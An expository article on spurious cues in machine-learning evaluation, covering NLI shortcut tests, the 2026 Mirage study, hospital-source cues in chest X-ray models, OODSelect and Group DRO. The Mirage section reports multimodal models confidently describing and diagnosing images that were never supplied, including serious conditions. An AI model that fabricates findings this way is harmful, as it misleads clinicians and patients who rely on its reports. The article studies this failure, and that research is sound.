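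A classifier trained on hypotheses alone shows that the data contain cues, but not that a classifier trained on both sentences uses them. HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, tests whether classifiers use cues based on shared words. In its pairs, all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, but the hypothesis does not always follow. For example, "the judge praised the lawyer" does not follow from "the judge was praised by the lawyer".

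Ravuru and Srivastava's results for HANS show how misleading an internal test can be. BERT was right on 84.6% of ordinary MNLI pairs but only 52.4% of HANS pairs, where guessing would score 50%. It did well when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but was right only 9.5% of the time when the hypothesis merely reordered the premise's words, as in the example of the judge. RoBERTa was right on 80.5% of those pairs, but on only 30.2% of pairs whose hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "the lawyer resigned" in "the judge near the lawyer resigned". BERT was right on 1.4% of these pairs.

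### Questions about images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, and submitted them without any image to models that accept both images and text. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, the study covered 12 models and had not been peer reviewed when it appeared as a preprint in March 2026.

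The researchers call it a mirage when a model describes a missing image without expressing any doubt. They used GPT-5 to judge the answers:

mirage rate = 100% − share of answers that mention a missing image or express uncertainty

The models the researchers tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. The answers could be very specific, as when Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd without a photograph of either.

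Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Its most common answers included serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt stated that there was one attachment, and they found that such a statement greatly increases the mirage rate. The models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own apps, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment. Telling a model that a missing image is attached is somewhat artificial, but a hospital's software could do the same if an upload failed and the prompt still referred to an image.

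### Benchmark scores without the images

The researchers then gave four models the questions from six established benchmarks, with and without the images or videos, and calculated a score for each combination:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Averages by benchmark ranged from 60% to 99% and tended to be highest on the medical benchmarks.

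Chance accounts for part of this. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model could get about half of them right by guessing. If it scored 75% with images, it would have a mirage score of 67% even if the text contained no cues at all. A fairer measure would subtract the accuracy expected from guessing:

adjusted score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

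Withholding the images lowers GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, from 71% to 57%. The model still keeps more than half of its advantage over guessing.

In the clearest demonstration, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, after removing the images. On the held-out test questions, it outscored all the leading models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The model had learned patterns in this question set, and the radiologists had no comparable training on it. The result shows that a very high score on this benchmark is possible without looking at an X-ray, but it doesn't measure how well radiologists read them.

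A model's score without the image also depends on how the tester withholds it. Benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, then remove the questions it gets right. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to guess in this way, it scored lower than when they left out the image without comment. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it scored lower when asked to guess in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. A tester who asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer from the text. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it treats the image as present, but they did not identify the mechanism.

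### Whether the models used the images they had

A high score without images shows that a model can do well on a benchmark without the evidence it is supposed to need, but the model may still use images when it has them. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and Asadi told Live Science that the models are very good at interpreting them.

B-Clean, the researchers' method for cleaning a benchmark, provides some evidence on this point. They test several models without images and remove every question that at least one of them answers correctly. They then test the models again, with images, on the remaining questions. The second column of figures below is calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly without images.

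| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
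| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

Every model had failed all of the cleaned MMMU-Pro questions without images, but with images the models answered 67% to 73% of them correctly. Fresh guesses among four options would be right about 25% of the time, so the images must have helped a great deal. The microscopy results look much worse. On the cleaned microscopy questions, a model that ignored the images would score zero if it always repeated its earlier answers and about 20% if it guessed afresh. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, which suggests that it often gave the same wrong answer with the image as without it.

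These figures also conflict with one of Asadi and colleagues' main claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. The counts in the cleaning experiment imply that images more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a separate run, but the claim still looks too strong.

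B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, which overstates how many questions had textual cues. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so B-Clean would discard nearly half of a benchmark that had no cues. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

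For a single answer, it is even harder to tell whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone cannot show whether it did, and compares a model's answers with and without the image as an indirect measure. If the answers match, the model may have relied on the text both times, or the image may have confirmed what the text suggested.

Asadi and colleagues nevertheless suggest making this comparison routinely in deployed systems, since an answer that stays the same without the image is suspect. They report that a heart-scan system using such checks reduced its mirage rate to zero without losing accuracy, citing a companion study by some of the same researchers.

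A more direct test keeps the text and changes the image so that the correct answer changes, such as by replacing a normal X-ray with one that shows a fracture. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. It moves one cue within the record of the agent's actions and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judgement must come from the cue.

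Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) asked the same question about sentence pairs. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that they used counterfactuals to study whether classifiers trained on both sentences rely on cues in the hypothesis. Their answer is in their title, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. That answer is compatible with the UNMASK results, because a classifier can take the premise into account and still give too much weight to a negation in the hypothesis.

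### When the score collapses

A benchmark may still contain simple cues even if models fail when part of the input is missing. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng et al., 2019) illustrates this with sentence pairs about crying children. The hypothesis "a boy is crying" contradicts some premises and follows from others, so it reveals little about the correct label on its own. But several of the contradicted premises mention a camera, because people tend to smile at cameras. A classifier could learn to predict a contradiction when the premise contains "camera" and the hypothesis contains "crying", without understanding either sentence.

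A test that withholds the premise cannot detect this cue, because the cue depends on a word from each sentence. Data audits that score attributes one at a time have the same weakness. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of tests for natural language inference, warns that a score near chance on part of the input does not mean that the data are free of cues. A high score would show that cues exist but not what they are.

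A tester who suspected that a classifier relied on the word "camera" could check with a counterfactual pair. If the child in the premise smiles at a dog instead of the camera, "a boy is crying" still contradicts the premise, so a classifier that changes its answer was relying on the word.

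## Testing at another hospital: chest X-rays and tissue slides

Altering an input tests one suspected cue at a time, whereas an external test does not require the tester to suspect any particular cue. The tester runs the finished model on data from another source, and if the model relies on a cue that is missing or different there, its accuracy should fall.

Hospitals suit such tests because each has its own scanners, procedures and mix of patients. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported what they believed was the first study of whether neural networks that read X-rays also work at other hospitals.

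### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained one neural network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both. They tested each network on held-out X-rays from its own source and on X-rays from elsewhere. They used the Indiana X-rays only for external tests.

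| Trained on | Tested on | Test | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | Internal | 0.750 | 0.721–0.778 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | External | 0.695 | 0.683–0.706 |
| NIH | Indiana | External | 0.725 | 0.644–0.807 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | Internal | 0.802 | 0.793–0.812 |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | External | 0.717 | 0.687–0.746 |
| Mount Sinai | Indiana | External | 0.756 | 0.674–0.838 |
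| Both | Both | Internal | 0.931 | 0.927–0.936 |
| Both | Indiana | External | 0.815 | 0.745–0.885 |

In three of the five external tests, the AUC was significantly lower than in the internal test. It was also lower in the other two, but both used the Indiana X-rays, only 39 of which showed pneumonia. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

Combining two hospitals' data improved the detector much less than its internal AUC of 0.931 suggests. When Zech and colleagues scored the same network on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as for the networks trained at a single hospital.

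The high combined score came largely from the difference in disease rates. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. The AUC depends on how often a model ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it. Consider a model that knows only which hospital an X-ray came from, and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. A rough calculation from the disease rates divides the pairs in the combined test into three kinds:

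- In about 73% of pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH. The model ranks all of these correctly.
- In about 25%, both X-rays are from the same hospital, so the model can only guess.
- In about 2%, the X-ray with pneumonia is from the NIH and the one without is from Mount Sinai. The model ranks all of these wrongly.

Its expected AUC is therefore 0.73 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 when they tried such a model on the actual data.

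The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore seems to have come mainly from an inflated internal score. It does not show that combining the data made the network worse elsewhere. At Indiana, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three, although the intervals overlap.

### Recognising the hospital from the X-ray

A network can exploit a difference in disease rates between hospitals only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

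Heatmaps showed that the network responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But covering the tokens would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of these regions were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

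One network could even distinguish departments within Mount Sinai, correctly sorting all 6,254 test X-rays by whether they came from inpatient wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model trained and used at a single hospital could still use the department to predict pneumonia.

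None of this proves that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue. To test whether they did, the researchers assembled five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every dataset had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
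| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal AUC was lowest when the rates were equal and rose as they moved apart in either direction. Because the datasets were designed to differ only in these rates, this is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The evidence that this made them worse elsewhere is weaker. The AUC at Indiana was lower for all four unbalanced datasets than for the balanced one, but even the lowest result's interval (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the balanced dataset's (0.645 to 0.819).

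### COVID-19 detectors trained on two sources

The hospital only partly predicted the diagnosis in the pneumonia data, but in many early datasets for detecting COVID-19, the source of an X-ray predicted it perfectly. Hospitals had published large collections of chest X-rays from before the pandemic, so researchers used these as negative examples and took the positive ones from other sources.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed a typical dataset of this kind. The negatives came from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays. The 408 positives came from an online collection of images taken from figures in scientific papers and from other websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the left and right markers, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

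They also assembled a second dataset whose sources were more alike. All its X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain, with the negatives from one hospital and the positives from several in the same regional system. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

All the networks did well in internal tests. Those trained on the first dataset lost half their predictive performance on the second, and those trained on the Valencian data also did much worse in the external test. Taking all the X-rays from one region did not solve the problem, perhaps because the positives still came from more hospitals than the negatives and from a different period.

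DeGrave and colleagues checked some other explanations for the fall. Simpler models had a similar gap between internal and external results, so the size of the network did not explain it. Another possibility was that X-rays in scientific papers show unusually clear signs of COVID-19, whereas many patients who test positive have no visible signs. The researchers therefore counted a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained.

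### Finding the cues behind the fall

DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to look for the cause of the problem that the external test had revealed. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the picture, the left and right markers, and arrows drawn on published images.

The researchers then used CycleGAN, a method that trains two image generators together. One turns negative X-rays into images that resemble positive ones, and the other does the reverse. Each generator is trained to produce images that a separate network, itself trained to detect generated images, cannot distinguish from real X-rays. Passing an image through both generators must also approximately reproduce the original. The generators' changes therefore show what distinguishes the two sets.

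Some of the changes were medically sensible, such as making the lungs cloudier to turn a negative image into a positive one. But the generators also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the image's borders. The COVID-19 classifiers' predictions reliably changed for the generated images. Because each image contained several changes, this doesn't show how much the cloudier lungs mattered compared with the markers.

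Editing X-rays by hand gave clearer evidence. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds for the negative X-ray more than the marker did, and none lowered the odds for the positive one more. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative X-ray, where they tended to appear in positive ones, raised the odds about 700-fold. These experiments show that markers and positioning can strongly affect the model, but they don't show how often these features determined its answers.

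### What an external test guarantees

If the labels are accurate, a good result on a random sample of a hospital's patients puts a statistical bound on the model's error rate, but only for that hospital and the period the sample covers. The test is therefore especially useful to a hospital that is considering a model and can try it on its own recent patients.

The result of a test at another hospital may not hold elsewhere. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues trained ten published types of model on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospitals (*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, 2024). The models performed adequately on British patients, about as well as radiologists, but poorly on X-rays from a hospital in Granada, Spain. A test at another British hospital would have given little warning of the poor performance in Granada.

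Results can also differ within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on an institution's patients from February 2020 to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second set of its patients that extended to January 2022. The two periods overlap, so time may not be the only reason for the difference.

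A good AUC does not guarantee accurate probabilities either, because it measures only whether the model ranks patients in the right order. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, and Zech and colleagues found that each hospital's network gave badly calibrated probabilities for the other's patients. A hospital that adopted such a model might have to choose a new threshold for raising an alarm, even if the model ranked patients well.

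An external test also can't detect a model's reliance on cues that both sites share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at both new and familiar hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex at both hospitals, a model can use sex as a cue and still pass the test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease, because half of it disappeared in the external test and shared cues could explain some of the rest. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the shared cues contributed.

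When performance falls, the test does not identify the cause, and there may be no spurious cue. Mount Sinai's X-rays came mostly from inpatients who were too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled the X-rays also counted pneumonia as present even if a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Either difference could change the AUC of a model that looked only at the lungs.

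The British and Spanish data differed in similar ways. The Granada X-rays had already been cropped and all came from one type of scanner. They counted as positive if the patient had tested positive within 24 hours of the X-ray, whereas the British data accepted a positive test from 14 days before the X-ray to 28 days after. An investigator would have to rule out these differences before blaming the fall on a cue.

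### When better models do worse on part of the data

Even a good external result may be an average that hides a failure. In this invented example, a developer tests three models at a new hospital and then divides its patients into two equal halves:

| Model | Internal accuracy | New hospital, all patients | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 85% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
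| C | 90% | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Across all patients, the models rank in the same order as in the internal test, but for the second half of patients the order is reversed. The model with the best internal score may have gained its advantage from a cue that improves its predictions for the first half and worsens them for the second.

Researchers who compare many models often find that those with better internal accuracy also do better on external data. They call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models form a rising line when plotted, and some have taken it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that the pattern often results from averaging over very different examples. They credit *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes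 Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) with showing that the pattern fails on some whole datasets when the models are diverse enough.

Their method, OODSelect, searches for parts of the new data where the order of the models reverses:

1. The researchers train many models on the original data, varying their design, starting point and settings. They trained between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset.
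2. They measure each model's internal accuracy and record which of the new examples it classifies correctly.
3. They choose a subset size, S, and give each new example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 that indicates how far it belongs to the subset.
4. An optimiser adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

   corr(internal accuracy, accuracy on the subset) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

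The search objective combines the correlation across models, after a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, with a penalty that keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The researchers then recalculate the correlation with models not used in the search. They repeat the search for other sizes and look for the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

They applied this to several standard datasets. The chest X-ray models learned from four collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the new data came from a fifth. The tissue-slide models learned to detect cancer in lymph nodes, and the new data came from two hospitals that had supplied no training slides. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and is less sensitive to outliers.

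| New data | Examples | Largest subset | Correlation, all | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
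| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". These percentages are the subset sizes, with the X-ray figure rounded down. But a correlation of −0.3 is only a weak tendency for better models to do worse, and it does not imply that the best model becomes the worst.

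The claim fits some of the results much better than others. For a subset of 40,000 X-rays, or 56% of the total, the rank correlation was −0.98, so the order of the models was almost completely reversed. The rank correlation was positive for the 250 sketches behind the 6% figure and for the slides from hospital 5, so the better models still tended to rank higher on both.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss. It could be close to −1 even if the best and worst models differed by only one percentage point on the subset. To judge the danger, a hospital would need the models' accuracies on those patients.

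### Could the search create these subsets by itself?

A computer that can choose freely among thousands of examples may find a subset with almost any property by chance. In the invented example above, someone could simply pick the patients whom model C had misdiagnosed and model A had not. Salaudeen and colleagues used several controls to rule out an explanation of this kind:

- They ran the search on 60% of the models, used another 20% to choose its settings and calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%. A pattern that came from chance errors by particular models should have disappeared in this last group.
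- They repeated this for the X-rays with entirely different families of network in the search and the final test. The reversal was weaker but still present.
- They drew random subsets of the same sizes, and these mostly kept the strong positive correlation of the full data.
- They selected the examples that the most models had misclassified. The correlation was usually near zero, which suggests that the reversal is not just a matter of difficult examples.
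- They compared subsets of different sizes and found that these overlapped more than independent random choices would.

These controls make chance an unlikely explanation, especially for the X-rays. The evidence is weaker for the everyday photographs. There, the subset of 800 had a correlation of −0.33 and the 800 most misclassified examples had −0.23, a difference well within the margin of error.

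The final test used new models but the same images. It shows that other models trained on the same data make similar mistakes on the chosen X-rays, but it doesn't show that the reversal would recur among the hospital's next patients. To show that, the researchers would need a rule for assigning new X-rays to the subset, and would need to test it on images the search had not used.

Labelling errors, rather than a spurious cue, could also explain why models that do better on the original data do worse on the selected X-rays. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "abnormal" by mistake, a better model is more likely to call it normal and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general models that work with both images and text, without training them on the original X-rays. The models that were more accurate on the original data tended to be more accurate on the selected X-rays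 too, with a correlation of 0.94. This counts against labelling errors as the explanation, because if most of the selected labels were wrong, the better general models should also have done worse. The researchers caution against concluding that such models are immune to spurious correlations, since the models may have relied on different cues or already seen the data.

OODSelect also doesn't identify the cue. In the wildlife photographs, the selected bobcats tended to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those it left out were more often in the centre of the picture and in daylight. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in the frequency of pleural disease and medical devices. The researchers asked AI models to describe the selected images, but the descriptions were unreliable. For example, one description of the everyday photographs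 was "x-ray or radiographic".

### Tumour grade and chest drains

If a tester already suspects that a model relies on a particular feature, a simpler check is to score the model on cases where that feature is the same. Suppose a model predicts from a microscope slide whether a tumour has a certain mutation. If the tester suspects that it relies on the tumour's grade, which describes how abnormal the cells look, they could score it separately on high-grade and low-grade tumours.

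A model can score well by recognising only a tumour's grade. If the mutation occurs in 60% of high-grade tumours and 10% of low-grade ones, and the two grades are equally common, such a model would have an AUC of 0.77 across all the tumours. Among tumours of the same grade, its AUC would be 0.5, because it would have no basis for ranking one above another.

Even a sound model can be expected to do somewhat worse within a grade, because the comparison removes the easy pairs in which grade and mutation point the same way. The tester should therefore also check whether the model does better than predictions based on grade alone. Pathologists already know the grade, so a model that adds little to it is little use to them. It could also mislead a doctor choosing a drug for tumours with a certain mutation, because the patients for whom grade gives the wrong answer are the ones who most need a separate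 test. An external test might not reveal the problem, because grade and mutation may well be linked at every hospital.

Chest drains are a similar cue that medical practice creates. A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space around the lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to let the air out. Zech and colleagues note that these tubes appear in many of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax. A network can therefore learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the leak. Treatment also affected the data on the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

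Such a model could do well at many hospitals, since they all use drains. But a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department has no drain yet. If the model found 95% of the cases with a drain and 40% of those without, and four in five test cases had a drain, it would find 84% overall. Someone who saw only that figure would miss the model's failure on untreated patients, the ones it is supposed to find. Researchers call this hidden stratification, in which a single label covers subgroups on which a model performs very differently.

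### Who defines the subgroups

A tester can expose the problem with drains by scoring the algorithm separately on X-rays with and without drains, but only if someone has recorded which X-rays show one, because the label "pneumothorax" does not include this information. Zech and colleagues could compare departments because Mount Sinai had recorded the department for most of its portable X-rays, but someone noticed the inverted colours only by looking at the images.

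Defining useful subgroups often takes medical knowledge. Harkness and colleagues found that their COVID-19 models routinely failed on cases that radiologists had graded as mild, and on patients with other lung diseases that look similar. Comparing results by age and sex would not have revealed either failure, though the models' performance varied with those too.

Small subgroups also give imprecise results. The Granada data included 100 mild cases, so if a model detected half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. With the 39 pneumonia cases from Indiana, the margin on the AUC was about 0.08. In a subgroup with ten cases, it would be roughly 0.16, so a measured AUC of 0.73 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.57 to 0.89.

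Testing more subgroups makes it more likely that one will seem to fail by chance. If a tester runs 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Combining features also leaves fewer cases in each subgroup. Two sexes, four age bands, three scanners and two departments make 48 subgroups, more than the number of pneumonia cases in the whole Indiana collection.

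## Retraining against a cue: birds on false backgrounds and coloured digits

A developer who has found a cue and recorded which examples contain it can use that record in training as well as in testing. Most corrective methods give more influence to the examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Researchers often compare these methods on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another, and a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images:

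| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |

After ordinary training, a standard image network had an average test accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0%.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which the 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If θ stands for the model's weights and L(g) for its average loss in group g, the objective is

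minimise over θ: max L(g)

An equivalent form gives each group a weight q(g), where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1:

minimise over θ: max over q of Σ q(g) · L(g)

The two forms are equal because the sum is largest when the worst group has all the weight. The second form lets the algorithm shift the weights gradually. It alternates between multiplying each group's weight by exp(η · L(g)), then rescaling the weights to add up to 1, and adjusting the model to reduce the weighted loss. In this simplified, invented example, η is 1 and the losses stay fixed:

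| Group | Loss | Weight at start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

In real training, the model would meanwhile get better at recognising waterbirds on land, so its loss on them would fall and the weight would move towards other groups.

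A model's accuracy on its worst group is the minimum for its overall accuracy on any mixture of the same groups. If it correctly classifies at least 90% of each group in the test, it will be at least 90% accurate in any region, however many of the waterbirds there stand on land, provided the birds and backgrounds within each group resemble those in the test.

Sagawa and colleagues also prove that, when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the algorithm approaches the lowest worst-group loss the model can achieve on the distribution the algorithm samples from. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so four times as many steps halve the bound. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the proof does not cover the networks they trained.

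A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often throughout training. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO. But on MNLI sentence pairs, grouped by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with equal sampling, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for Group DRO. Equal sampling ignores how hard each group is to learn, and it apparently overemphasized a rare group at the expense of the others.

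### Why large networks need strong regularisation

Large networks can memorise their training images, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The training loss is then close to zero even in the worst group, so Group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. But memorising those 56 images does not help a network recognise other waterbirds on land.

Regularisation limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty on large weights, 10,000 times stronger than the usual setting, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has memorised everything. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

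| Settings | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

A regularised network cannot fit every image, so the training objective determines which images it gets wrong. With ordinary training, the network loses accuracy on the rare groups, which is why regularisation alone made the problem worse. With group DRO, it loses some accuracy on the common groups instead.

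Sagawa and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that Group DRO does no better than ordinary training under the usual settings. Both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender. On Waterbirds, Group DRO was 17 percentage points better even without the extra regularisation.

Small groups remain easier to memorise than large ones. With the strong penalty, accuracy under Group DRO was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy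 from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Using a first model's mistakes

Group DRO needs to know the cue's value for every training example, which can be expensive to record. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) propose a way to avoid this in *Just Train Twice*. A network that relies on the background will misclassify many of the birds on unusual backgrounds, so its mistakes can indicate which images to emphasise:

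1. The developer trains a first model in the ordinary way, but stops early so that it does not memorise the exceptions.
2. The developer collects the training examples that this model misclassifies.
3. The developer trains a second model on all the data, with each of the collected examples repeated λ times:

   total loss = λ · Σ loss on the first model's mistakes + Σ loss on all other examples

Liu and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

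| Method | Waterbirds | Blond hair | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. The Waterbirds result for ordinary training is well above the 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' first experiment, so the size of the improvement depends partly on how well the developer tunes the baseline.

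The first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but its mistakes did not reliably identify images with misleading backgrounds. The proportions that Liu and colleagues report imply that it misclassified about 260 training images, of which only 49 were waterbirds on land and about 70 were landbirds on water. More than half were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. The researchers suggest this is because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. Repeating the misclassified waterbirds on water still helped, since leaving them out of the repeated set lowered the final worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

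The mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images. When Liu and colleagues replaced every misclassified image with a random one from the same group, the result was almost the same, at 86%.

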